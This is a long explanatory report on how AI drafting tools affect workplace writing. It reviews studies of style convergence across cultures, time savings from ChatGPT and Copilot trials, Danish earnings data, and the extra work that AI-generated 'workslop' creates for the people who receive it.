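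Rewriting also made authors more likely to be mistaken for people who were older, male, politically liberal or less empathetic. It largely erased the link between gender and negative emotion words, but people high in neuroticism still used more of those words than others did.

Part of the lost accuracy may come from the method, because the programs had learned from human text and could have missed clues that were still present in an unfamiliar style. A program trained on rewritten texts might detect some of those clues. But a colleague reading a rewritten email is at first in a similar position to the original programs, because they learned to judge people from what those people wrote themselves.

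### Emails from Japan and the United States

The experiment by Sakai and colleagues is the closest to ordinary office use. They analyzed emails from 175 full-time employees, 86 Japanese and 89 American, who wrote in their own languages. Each participant wrote three emails to a supervisor they had supposedly known for years, one to request leave at short notice, one to disagree with a plan and one to turn down a project. They wrote the first email unaided. For the other two, they could click a button to get a draft, which they were free to edit or ignore.

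One draft was direct and the other was indirect and apologetic, and their order varied. Researchers call the direct style low-context and the indirect style high-context, because indirect messages leave more for the reader to infer from the situation. The team measured style by counting markers such as hedges, apologies and polite request forms per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of these markers than Americans when writing unaided, as the team had predicted when it preregistered the study.

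| Participants | Draft | Average change in markers per 100 words | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Direct | −3.70 | 87% |
| Japanese | Indirect | +0.23 | 90% |
| American | Direct | −0.53 | 95% |
| American | Indirect | +4.90 | 94% |

Drafts in the other culture's style changed people's emails 9 to 16 times as much as drafts in their own culture's style. Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive and influence the writer more.

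The numbers don't require any special influence. If r is retention, then roughly:

> style of sent email = r × style of draft + (1 − r) × writer's own style
>
> change in style = r × (style of draft − writer's own style)

Suppose a Japanese employee normally uses 10 markers of indirectness per 100 words and keeps 90 percent of any AI draft. A direct draft with 5 markers per 100 words changes the employee's style by 0.9 × (5 − 10), or −4.5. An indirect draft with 10 changes it by 0.9 × (10 − 10), or zero. The employee keeps the same share of both drafts, but the direct draft causes a larger change because it is further from the employee's usual style.

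Americans kept about the same share of both drafts, and Japanese participants kept slightly less of the mismatched one. If mismatched drafts really had more influence, people should have kept more of them. So the participants resisted a foreign style a little, if they responded to it at all. Many may not have noticed it, since 40 percent of the Americans said both drafts felt equally natural.

More importantly, the emails people wrote with a draft retained little of their own style. In the team's statistical model, each extra marker in a participant's unaided email was associated with a change 0.93 markers lower when that person used a draft, so people who started far apart ended up close together. Some of this is probably noise, because the unaided email dealt with a different situation and an unusually apologetic email would tend to be followed by a more normal one anyway. But the result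 is what one would expect if the draft determined the style almost completely.

The sizes of the shifts are harder to generalize to real offices. The researchers generated 54 drafts and chose the pairs that differed most, to make any effect easier to detect. All the indirect drafts chosen came from Japanese prompts, and all the direct ones came from English prompts. A Japanese employee who prompts in Japanese would normally get something closer to the indirect version, so most employees would probably experience a shift smaller than 3.70.

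The analysis also leaves out the 3 of 89 Japanese participants and 50 of 139 Americans who didn't generate both drafts. Some of those Americans said they wanted to express themselves or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The retention figures therefore cover only people willing to use a draft, and the average effect on all American employees would be smaller.

### Whose style the writing moves toward

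Agarwal and colleagues found convergence even when the AI supplied only short suggestions. In their study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English, about a favorite food, a public figure, a holiday and a two-week leave. About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. In that group, AI wrote 53 percent of the Indians' text and 42 percent of the Americans'. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it.

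The most striking result came from the leave request. Without AI, a program correctly identified the writer as Indian or American from 82.9 percent of the emails. With AI, that fell to 60 percent, and always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55 percent of the time. These percentages are imprecise because they rest on roughly 120 emails, but the drop is large. Leave requests don't mention things like favorite dishes, so the program must have relied on subtler differences, which the AI suggestions mostly removed. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, since errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

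With AI suggestions, Indians moved toward Americans' usual style more than Americans moved toward Indians' style. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the model's Western bias. Its first suggestions were pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the holiday, which supports their explanation. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while a text written with AI ended in "happiness and warmth". But Indians also accepted more suggestions, and a group that takes more of its text from a model will move further toward the model's style, whatever that style is.

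AI drafts can also differ in ways the writer didn't ask for. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a Johns Hopkins University study led by Katherine Van Koevering, researchers had GPT-4 reword real chatbot prompts for professional writing, using features that earlier research associates with women or with men. The features associated with women included hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", and adjectives such as "lovely". Dunham (2026) reports in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* that prompts with these features led to simpler and less formal emails, job applications and resignation letters from all four models the team tested.

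Adding a man's or a woman's name had almost no effect, so the models were responding to the phrasing. A man or a woman who writes this way could get the plainer draft. Van Koevering told Dunham that the models echoing the prompt accounted for at most a third of the difference in complexity. The team also asked an AI model which drafts sounded more competent, and it usually chose those from prompts with features associated with men, though this is weak evidence of what a colleague would think.

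These findings suggest that the idea of a single AI voice is too simple. The models seem to write in a narrow range of styles, but a hesitant prompt can produce a different style within that range than a confident one. People who use AI to sound more formal may get a less formal draft if they ask tentatively.

Workers are divided on whether AI has made their messages sound less like them. Omni Calculator surveyed 921 US workers in June 2026 for *Is AI Killing Your Workplace Personality?* Twenty-two percent thought their messages now sounded less like them and more generic, 17 percent thought they sounded more like "the real them", 34 percent noticed no change, and the rest said they didn't use AI for messages. Forty percent had dropped small typos and imperfections since they started using AI, and 57 percent had felt the personality disappear from a coworker's messages.

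This survey is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own style and the calculator website behind it benefits from attention. Its headline figure is that a quarter of AI users say they sound less like themselves. That figure seems to rely on one answer in which 13 percent of workers said they don't use AI for messages, but in another answer 25 percent said so. Using 25 percent would raise the share to 29 percent. Either way, nearly as many people reported gaining a voice as losing one.

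### Business email before AI

Business email was formulaic long before ChatGPT, and LLMs learned phrases like "finds you well" from human writing, so one could argue that AI has changed little. Formulas are also useful, because a manager with forty unread emails can find the request faster when it is in the usual place.

Zindulka and colleagues compared email replies that different people wrote to the same message with the same instructions. Replies written without AI were already fairly similar, with an average score of 0.58, but full AI drafts averaged 0.76. The score mainly reflects meaning, which suggests that the AI replies were more alike in what they said as well as in how they said it. They were also much longer, averaging 536 characters against 303, and the extra text can't have contained many facts that the participants hadn't supplied.

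Leave requests are among the most formulaic kinds of email, yet in those that Agarwal and colleagues collected, the writer's country could still be identified more than four times out of five when the request was written without AI. The old formulas left room for differences between people, but AI suggestions removed most of those differences. AI has also spread formulas of its own, such as the "It's not just X, it's Y" that Pew counted on web pages.

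The objection holds for routine messages such as the leave request, but it is much weaker for a note of congratulations or an apology, where the sender's own words matter most.

### Designs that may keep more of the writer

Smaller suggestions might help if the problem is that people accept whole drafts. Zindulka and colleagues built a tool that lets users tap a sentence in an email they received and answer just that sentence, either in their own words or by choosing a suggestion. AI can then turn the pieces into a finished reply. Similarity fell only from 0.76 with full drafts to 0.73, largely because people used the finishing step for three-quarters of their emails. Similarity was 0.68 when they skipped that step, though people who skip it may be the ones who like to write for themselves. Replies written with the tool were also somewhat more likely than full drafts to miss a key fact. Since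 Agarwal and colleagues also tested short suggestions, shorter suggestions seem to reduce the convergence without coming close to preventing it.

Software can also ask questions before it drafts anything. Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, built a tool called ResQ that turns an incoming email into a short list of questions and writes a reply from the answers. In a controlled experiment with 12 remote participants, ResQ took less effort than ordinary prompting, and outside raters judged the emails about equally good. But participants felt less as if they had written the emails themselves.

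Miura and colleagues didn't measure whether the emails were more distinctive. Questions should help in principle, because they draw out facts that a bare prompt leaves out. ResQ's weakness is that the model also writes the answer options, although users can add their own. One participant "barely thought about the counterpart" while picking from the list. Two people who choose the same options will probably get much the same email. Open questions, such as why the writer needs that particular week, would take longer to answer but should draw out more details specific to the writer.

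Software can also match drafts to the writer's style, as Gmail now tries to do by drawing on earlier messages. Sakai and colleagues recommend matching drafts to the writer's cultural style, but have not tested this. In their experiment, participants given drafts in their own culture's style kept at least 90 percent of the text and their average style hardly changed, which hints that this could work.

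That hint is weaker than it looks, because everyone in a group received the same draft for a given situation. The drafts kept the average Japanese style, but they would have made an unusually blunt Japanese employee sound as apologetic as the rest. To find out whether matching each person's style works, researchers would have to compare people's AI-assisted emails with what the same people wrote before. Sakai and colleagues warn that software that infers a user's style automatically could stereotype people, while asking users to set it themselves adds a step before they can send an email.

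## What the writer gains in time and quality

Drafting an email with AI may still be worthwhile if it saves time, even if the result sounds like everyone else's. In experiments on single writing tasks, people with a chatbot finish much sooner and their writing gets better grades. The time savings in real offices are smaller and harder to measure, and economists have not found an effect on workers' pay. Nearly all of this evidence covers only the writer's time, not any time that recipients lose to a poor draft.

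### An early experiment with ChatGPT

Later studies of AI at work usually cite Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Soon after ChatGPT's release, Noy and Zhang recruited 444 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each participant did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Between the two tasks, half the participants signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had a similar interruption.

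Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing which ones involved ChatGPT. Most participants earned more for better grades, which gave them a reason to take the work seriously.

On the second task, the group offered ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average, 37 percent less than the other group's 27. Its average grade was 4.5, compared with 3.8 for the other group. In the version published in *Science*, which had 453 participants, time fell by 40 percent and quality rose by 18 percent, as Winn reports in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* (2023). The effect of using ChatGPT is probably somewhat larger than these figures, because about a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it, and 10 to 20 percent of the other group did.

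ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers. Without it, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second (the correlation between the two grades was 0.49), but with it the correlation was only 0.25. People with low grades on the first task improved, people with high grades kept theirs, and both groups got faster.

This doesn't mean the weaker writers became better at writing. Of the participants with ChatGPT, 68 percent said they submitted its first output unedited, so many of the second grades were grades for ChatGPT's writing. When Noy and Zhang had the evaluators grade some raw ChatGPT output, it did about as well as the participants' texts. Participants who worked longer after pasting in the draft didn't get higher grades. The gap seems to have narrowed because people who would have written different things handed in similar text, and drafts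 from different offices sound alike for much the same reason.

Participants said they normally spent about half their time on a rough draft and a quarter on editing. With ChatGPT, the reported share for drafting fell by more than half and the share for editing more than doubled. Yet most people said they had changed nothing, and on average they were active for only three minutes after pasting in a large block of text. They may have counted reading the draft as editing.

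Evaluators' grades for originality rose about as much as their other grades. The writing could still have become more uniform, because a reader can find a press release original even if fifty others resemble it.

### What one task leaves out

Noy and Zhang's setup favored ChatGPT. The participants were anonymous, so the tasks couldn't require knowledge of a particular company or client. The researchers also had to write explicit instructions for each task, which a participant could presumably paste into the chatbot. An employee often has to figure out what a message should say before asking for a draft.

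Nobody checked the facts in the texts, so a fluent report with a wrong figure could have received a good grade. Noy told Winn that the speed gains may be smaller in real jobs because people need time to check facts and write prompts.

A large saving on one task can be a small saving across a whole job. Suppose a manager spends 5 hours of a 40-hour week writing things that ChatGPT could draft. If using it every time cuts those hours by 40 percent, the manager saves 2 hours, or 5 percent of the week. Most people would save less, because they would forget to use it, distrust it for some messages or try it on tasks it does badly. To measure how much people save in practice, researchers have to give them the tool and let them decide when to use it.

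### A Copilot trial in 66 companies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Microsoft allowed each firm to buy only 300 Copilot licenses at the time, and the firms agreed to allocate at least 50 of them at random. Half the workers received Copilot in the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. The firms were asked to keep to the random allocation for six months, and they didn't require anyone to use Copilot for particular tasks.

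The random allocation matters because efficient people may be quicker to try new software. If firms had compared people who chose to use Copilot with people who didn't, they couldn't have told whether any time saved was due to Copilot or to the people who chose it.

The researchers measured time from the logs of Microsoft's programs, which record when someone opens an email, joins a meeting or edits a document. They could not see any content, so the trial is good evidence about time but provides no evidence about whether the emails got better or worse.

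| Weekly measure | Average before the trial | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Estimated change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Email threads answered | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours |
| Time in Word (regular Word users) | 1.6 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours |
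| Documents completed (regular Word users) | 0.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically significant. Workers offered Copilot spent 11 percent less time on email, and those who used it in at least half the weeks spent an estimated 31 percent less. They answered about as many threads as before and at about the same speed, so they don't seem to have saved time by ignoring messages.

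Meetings didn't change in a similar way, although workers used Copilot more often in Teams than in any other program. People also didn't complete more documents, and Dillon and colleagues saw no sign that they took on different responsibilities. The researchers argue that anyone can change how they handle their own inbox, but shorter meetings require colleagues to agree. That seems plausible, since the median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. Results were similar in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, but even there an average of only 37 percent of close colleagues had it, so the trial can't show what happens when a whole department adopts Copilot at once.

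The main problem for this report is that the email figure combines reading and writing. Copilot helps with both, and the logs don't show how much each contributed to the 1.3 hours, so attributing all of it to AI drafting would be a mistake.

Microsoft also has an interest in the results because it sells Copilot. Its marketing team recruited the firms, and three of the four researchers work for Microsoft Research. The firms had volunteered to be early adopters, so they may have been unusually keen. But random allocation makes it hard to show a saving that doesn't exist, and the researchers reported several results unfavorable to Copilot, including low usage. The average worker with a license used it in only 41 percent of weeks, and firm averages ranged from 6 to 75 percent.

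### Why the reported savings differ

People have quoted time savings from this one trial ranging from half an hour to more than three and a half hours a week. The researchers published several versions of their results, with different measures and definitions of a user.

| Version | What it measures | Saving for everyone offered Copilot | Saving for users | Who counts as a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
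| January 2025 | Time reading emails | 12 minutes | 31 minutes | People who used it at least once a week |
| April 2025 | Time on email | 1.4 hours | 3 hours | People who "used the tool" |
| May 2025 | Time on email | 1.3 hours | 3.6 hours | People who used it in at least half the weeks |
| November 2025 | Time on email | | About 2 hours | The 80 percent who used it |

The January figures come from *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56 of the firms. The April figures come from an earlier abstract of *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*.

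The January figures are much lower because they cover only the time an email was open for reading, which averaged 2.8 hours a week. The later versions count whole email sessions. A session starts when someone opens an email and ends when they have gone 15 minutes without opening another. If an employee opens one email at 10:00, works on a spreadsheet and opens the next email at 10:14, all 14 minutes count as email time, so the 11.7 hours include some other work.

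Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot users did their email in fewer, more concentrated blocks, which gave them almost four more hours a week in email-free stretches of at least 30 minutes. Some of the 3.6-hour saving may therefore be time people already spent on other work between emails, which the logs counted as email time until they checked their inboxes less often. Fewer interruptions are still a benefit, but a different one from writing emails faster.

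The other differences come from how the researchers estimate the saving for users. They can't simply compare regular users with everyone else, because people chose how much to use Copilot. Instead, they start from the average saving for everyone offered it and assume that regular users account for all of it:

> saving per regular user = saving per person offered ÷ share of people whom the offer turned into regular users
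>
> 3.6 = 1.3 ÷ share
>
> share = 1.3 ÷ 3.6 = 0.36, or 36 percent

Offering Copilot to workers led about 36 percent of them to use it regularly, so the estimate attributes the whole saving to that group.

This overstates the time saved by regular users if occasional users also saved time. Suppose another 50 percent of workers used Copilot occasionally and saved one hour a week each. They would account for 0.5 hours of the 1.3-hour average, and regular users would account for the other 0.8. Each regular user would then have saved 0.8 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.2 hours a week, instead of 3.6.

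A wider definition of a user avoids most of this problem and gives a lower figure, because it divides the total among more people. The newest estimate, about two hours for the 80 percent who used Copilot, is probably the best one for a typical user. It doesn't exactly match the May figures, since 80 percent of 2 hours is 1.6 hours rather than 1.3. Rounding could explain part of the difference, and so could Copilot use by some members of the control group. Their use narrows the gap in use between the groups, so the same average saving implies a larger saving per user.

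The 1.3-hour figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to buy licenses for everyone, because some of its staff will also hardly use the tool. For an employee who already uses Copilot most days, the figure for users is more relevant.

The estimates for documents also changed between versions. In the January version, Dillon and colleagues reported that users completed Word documents 12 percent faster. In the May version, the overall change was not distinguishable from zero. Only documents with several contributors showed a clear improvement, which was about 25 percent for regular users. The claim that Copilot speeds up document writing in general is therefore much weaker than the claim about email.

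### Government trials

Governments have also tested Copilot on their own staff. Their published results include the Australian Government's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* and three evaluations from the United Kingdom. The British evaluations are worth comparing because they cover similar questions with different methods.

In late 2024, 20,000 civil servants were given Copilot for three months. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) estimates that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Users chose their time savings from a list of ranges, and the evaluators used the middle of each range. There was no comparison group. Drafting documents was among the tasks with the largest savings, at 24 minutes.

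The 26-minute figure is probably too high for the average license holder, because the survey seems to have missed many of the people who saved no time. Only 7,115 people answered it, and 2 percent of them said they hadn't used Copilot at all, but usage data showed that about 20 percent of license holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without it, and adjusted for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. It estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, including 25 minutes on writing emails. It's hard to see how the saving on one task can exceed the total. If 19 minutes is the average per task, someone who does all eight would save about two and a half hours a day, which seems far too much. The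 comparison group is an improvement on the larger trial, but managers and colleagues often chose who got a license, and all the times are people's own estimates.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) accounts for wasted effort most carefully. The department gave about 30 percent of its 1,000 licenses to randomly chosen staff and the rest to volunteers. For a week, license holders recorded in a diary how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they didn't use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted all the time spent on it as lost.

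Suppose an employee spends 10 minutes using Copilot to draft an email that would otherwise have taken 25. They save 15 minutes if they send it, but lose 10 if they throw it away. A survey that only asks people how much time they save can easily miss such losses.

With this method, the evaluators still found the largest time savings in written tasks, while scheduling and generating images took longer with Copilot than without it. They found no evidence that the department had become more productive, and the colleagues without Copilot whom they interviewed had noticed no improvement in those who had it. This is weak evidence against a gain, since they interviewed only six such colleagues and only 32 percent of license holders returned a diary.

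The results of these trials broadly match those of the 66-company trial, in which people also saved some time on written work. Twenty-six minutes a day is a little over two hours a week, close to the newest estimate for Copilot users. The match may be partly coincidence, because the civil servants estimated their savings on all tasks, while the company logs measured only email.

All of these studies tested software from 2023 to early 2025. There doesn't seem to be a comparable randomized trial of workplace writing with the models of late 2026, which write better drafts and can find more of the facts themselves. Savings could well be larger now, but not necessarily by much, because they also depend on how people use the tools and how carefully they check the results.

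### Earnings and hours in Denmark

If AI makes people faster, they might earn more or work less. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark by linking survey answers about chatbots to official records of pay and hours. Their main survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots are especially likely to affect, including office clerks, marketing professionals, journalists and lawyers.

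They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how pay changed for two groups:

> effect = change in users' pay − change in similar non-users' pay

If pay rose by 8 percent after ChatGPT's release for both users and similar non-users, the estimated effect is zero. Permanent differences between the groups cancel out, so it doesn't matter if users always earned more.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, those who reported large productivity gains, and those whose workplaces encouraged AI use and provided tools and training.

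These results are compatible with users saving time. In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saved at 3 percent, or about 1.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Even if all of that had gone into pay, the effect would have been only slightly larger than the 2 percent they can rule out. Among users, 85 percent said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. An employee who finishes emails sooner and moves on to other work has more time for that work, but not necessarily higher pay or a shorter day.

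Official records can also miss some benefits. The 66-company trial suggests that some people answer fewer emails in the evening, but this may not change their recorded hours. The method compares users with non-users, so it wouldn't detect an effect that reached both groups equally, such as when an employer shares the gains among all staff. It also assumes that both groups' pay would have changed in the same way without AI. This is reasonable because their pay followed similar paths before ChatGPT, but it can't be proved.

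The Danish data cover every use of chatbots, including programming and search, so they are only indirect evidence about writing. They also end in December 2024. Still, they are a good reason to distrust estimates that calculate a company's gain by multiplying the minutes saved per email by the number of employees.

### The work a draft still needs

A person who writes with AI saves less than the time it takes to write the text by hand:

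> net saving = time to write by hand − (time to prompt + time to check + time to edit)

For short messages, writing the prompt can take up most of the time AI saves. The good version of the leave request to Dana was 40 words, and the prompt that produced it was 29. Typing those 29 words and reading the result probably takes about as long as writing the email. A one-line prompt is faster, but it produces the vague draft that Dana can't approve. AI helps more when the text is long compared with what the writer needs to tell it, or when the software can look up the facts, though someone then has to check them.

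For *Context Collapse* (2026), Moss, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals who used AI frequently, including a web content writer, an accountant and a physician. Their tools often produced generic results because they lacked background the professionals took for granted, such as who the client was and what the project required. The professionals had to supply this background and rework the output, which Moss and colleagues think may limit the gains in efficiency. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this problem is or how much time the extra work takes, but one wouldn't expect frequent users to exaggerate it.

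Revising an AI draft can take more work when the writer's circumstances differ from those most common in the training data. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. The interviewees used AI to write a first draft, which was rarely the hard part, and then revised it until it was safe to send to a client who would hold them responsible for it.

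What Abdulhamid and colleagues call "release work" included checking the draft against professional standards, looking for real sources when the AI's references were useless, and deciding what not to delegate. Drafts also contained mistakes about local institutions, market customs and ways of speaking. People rewrote the drafts in their own voice, added restrictions to the prompt, replaced foreign information with local sources or tried another chatbot. Sometimes they gave up because the draft wasn't worth the effort of fixing it.

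Models have improved since 2023, so some of these errors are probably rarer now. Even a correct draft will still need someone to check it before it goes out, because the business has to answer to the client for what it sends.

In Britain, many users at the Department for Work and Pensions thought Copilot improved clarity and tone but described its drafts as a starting point that needed human editing. In that country's cross-government trial, an HR participant worried about errors in grievance cases and performance evaluations. In Denmark, 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks workers described consisted of reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some of the time AI saves on drafting therefore goes into work that didn't exist before.

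The interviewees described editing drafts heavily, but participants in the experiments had no client to lose and mostly sent drafts almost unchanged. The experiments therefore probably overstate the time people save on important messages, though they may be more accurate for routine ones that nobody checks carefully.

### Writers with a language disadvantage

Time saved may be a poor measure of the benefit for people who find writing unusually hard. One dyslexic civil servant in the cross-government trial had always struggled with tone in writing and found that Copilot made it "more refined". Another, who has dyspraxia, a condition that affects coordination, told the Government Digital Service, "Emails are so much easier when using M365 Copilot."

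The Department for Business and Trade found that neurodiverse staff (usually meaning people with conditions such as dyslexia, ADHD or autism) were significantly more satisfied with Copilot than their colleagues. Staff whose first language wasn't English reported benefits for their well-being, technical abilities and career ambitions, though the department describes this evidence as anecdotal.

These reports are believable, and they fit with Liang and colleagues' finding that AI use was slightly more common in complaints from areas with fewer college graduates. But writers can be satisfied with AI without writing better or faster. None of the trials compared dyslexic or second-language writers with and without AI, so we can't tell from them whether these writers gain more than others or simply appreciate the help more.

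Noy and Zhang's experiment had a less encouraging result. They tested whether ChatGPT helped people more if their writing was weak compared with their other skills, for example if they had good ideas but struggled to put them on paper. Those people's grades didn't improve much more than other participants' did, and they weren't willing to pay more for ChatGPT. But all the participants were college graduates who had worked in jobs that involve writing, so few of them probably had serious difficulty with it. The result may not apply to someone who spends an hour on a five-line email in a second language.

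Writers who use the tool because they are less fluent in the language may also find it harder to check its output. A native speaker can often tell when a polite phrase sounds cold or a promise is stronger than intended, but a less fluent writer may miss both. Writers can also lose some of their own style. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indian participants moved toward American usage when they accepted AI suggestions. Many people will find the help worth that loss, especially if they would otherwise have to ask a colleague to correct every important email.

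## What AI-drafted messages do to the people who receive them

Suppose a project manager has AI draft an update for six colleagues and saves 10 minutes. The draft is wordy and never makes clear which deadline has moved, so each colleague spends 3 extra minutes working it out. For the team as a whole:

> net saving = time the sender saves − number of readers × extra time per reader
>
> 10 − (6 × 3) = −8 minutes

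The team loses 8 minutes, although a study of the project manager alone would record a saving of 10. With only three readers, the team would have saved a minute. If AI had instead made the update clearer and saved each reader a minute, the team would have saved 16 minutes. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect on readers separately, and few have done so.

### Why reading doesn't get cheaper

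AI makes text much easier to write, but a reader still has to work out whether it is correct and what to do about it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) makes this point about research. An author structures an argument once, while everyone who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. The same is true of an email to a whole department, but most work emails probably have only a few recipients, which limits how much time one bad draft can waste.

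Extra length probably adds little to the burden of an email. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, full AI drafts averaged 233 more characters than replies people wrote themselves, which is about 40 words, or roughly ten seconds of reading. Someone who received fifty such emails a day would spend only about eight more minutes reading.

Missing information makes more work for the recipient. If Dana gets the leave request that AI wrote from a bare prompt, Dana has to write back to ask which week, wait for an answer and then return to the request. The employee, who saved perhaps a minute, also has to write a second email.

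Polish makes missing substance harder to notice. The economists Fahn and Li argue that length, polish and coherence used to be imperfect but informative signals of effort, so weak work was often easy to spot. Sloppy writing in a memo gave readers a reason to check the numbers, but an AI draft can be fluent even if the sender never read it.

Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66 percent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure includes people who did so only once, so it doesn't measure how often unchecked text reaches a reader. Lockey and Gillespie also mention that Deloitte Australia apologized after an A$440,000 report it had prepared for the federal government turned out to contain several AI-generated errors.

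Some recipients complain that coworkers' use of AI leaves them with extra work. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches them. The question didn't mention time or effort, but 187 people, almost a fifth of those whose answers were analyzed, described senders who left them to check, shorten or redo the work. One objected to polished drafts whose confident tone "hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Another asked a colleague a question and got back a chatbot's answer that the employee could have generated alone.

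These answers show that the problem exists and that people resent it, but not how common it is, because the question invited complaints and every respondent worked for a technology company where AI use is routine.

### The workslop survey

Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward, so the recipient has to fix it. Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab coined the term in September 2025. They had surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers, who read a definition of workslop but not the word itself, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*.

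BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40 percent of respondents had received workslop in the past month. They estimated that it made up 15.4 percent of all the work they received, and that each incident took up 1 hour and 56 minutes of their time. A second BetterUp article, *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, reports that 54 percent of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5 percent of other employees.

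Later publications give slightly different numbers:

| Publication | Respondents | Received workslop | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The hidden cost of workslop* | 1,150 | 40% | 1 hour 56 minutes per incident |
| *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* | 1,004 | 40% | 1 hour 51 minutes per incident |
| *Workslop* | 962 | 38% | 3.4 hours a month |

The last row comes from *Workslop*, a research paper that describes its sample as representative of full-time American desk workers. In all three publications, about 53 percent of respondents admitted to sending some workslop themselves, so the numbers probably come from one survey with different rules for excluding answers. The results differ so little that it hardly matters which version one uses, but they shouldn't count as three pieces of evidence.

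Respondents probably had pieces of work larger than emails in mind when they gave the 15.4 percent figure, so the survey provides little evidence about ordinary email. If each incident takes almost two hours, 3.4 hours a month is fewer than two incidents. For two incidents to make up 15.4 percent of the work someone receives, that person could receive only about 13 pieces of work a month. This is plausible for reports and slide decks, but many people get more than 13 emails in a morning.

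### What the $9 million estimate includes

The survey's most quoted result is that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees more than $9 million a year. The researchers used respondents' salaries and time estimates to calculate a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. Forty percent of 10,000 is 4,000 employees, so:

> $186 × 12 months × 4,000 employees = $8.9 million

Some reports give the $186 as the cost per employee rather than per affected employee. That would bring the total to $22 million, so the headline figure makes sense only if the $186 applies only to the 40 percent.

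The larger problem is what counts as a loss. BetterUp's second article adds that the 1 hour and 51 minutes per incident was only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work without AI. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp researcher, repeated the comparison to the journalist Katie Jacobs. Recipients would apparently have spent about an hour and a half on the task in any case, perhaps because reading, discussing and revising a colleague's work takes time even when the work is decent. If the $186 covers the full time, as BetterUp's description suggests, then the part due to AI is much smaller:

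> $8.9 million × 20 ÷ 111 = $1.6 million

This lower figure is also imprecise, because it relies on people's guesses about how long they would have spent on a hypothetical document. But a cost estimate should count only the extra time, and BetterUp's own numbers suggest that most of the $9 million covers time people would have spent anyway.

BetterUp calls the $9 million "a floor, not a ceiling" because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover. It also leaves out any time that senders saved. Averaged across all desk workers, a loss of 3.4 hours a month for 38 percent of them is about 78 minutes a month. In the 66-company trial, workers offered Copilot spent about 78 minutes less on email every week. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different people and kinds of work, but it suggests that workslop at the reported level would reduce the gains from AI without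 eliminating them.

All the time estimates depend on memory. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) points out that no one knows how accurately workers judge the time they spend on rework. People recalling an incident will probably think of a bad one, which would push the average up.

Recipients also had to guess whether AI was involved. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people who were told nothing about AI use judged senders almost exactly as if the senders had written without it, which suggests that readers rarely suspect AI in an ordinary message. They may start to suspect it when the work is bad, in which case the survey would count some poor human work as workslop and miss AI-generated work good enough to go unnoticed.

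Employees wrote useless memos long before ChatGPT, as Axios notes. This survey can't show how much poor work AI has added, because it didn't measure how much people received in 2021 or have recipients rate work without knowing how their colleagues produced it.

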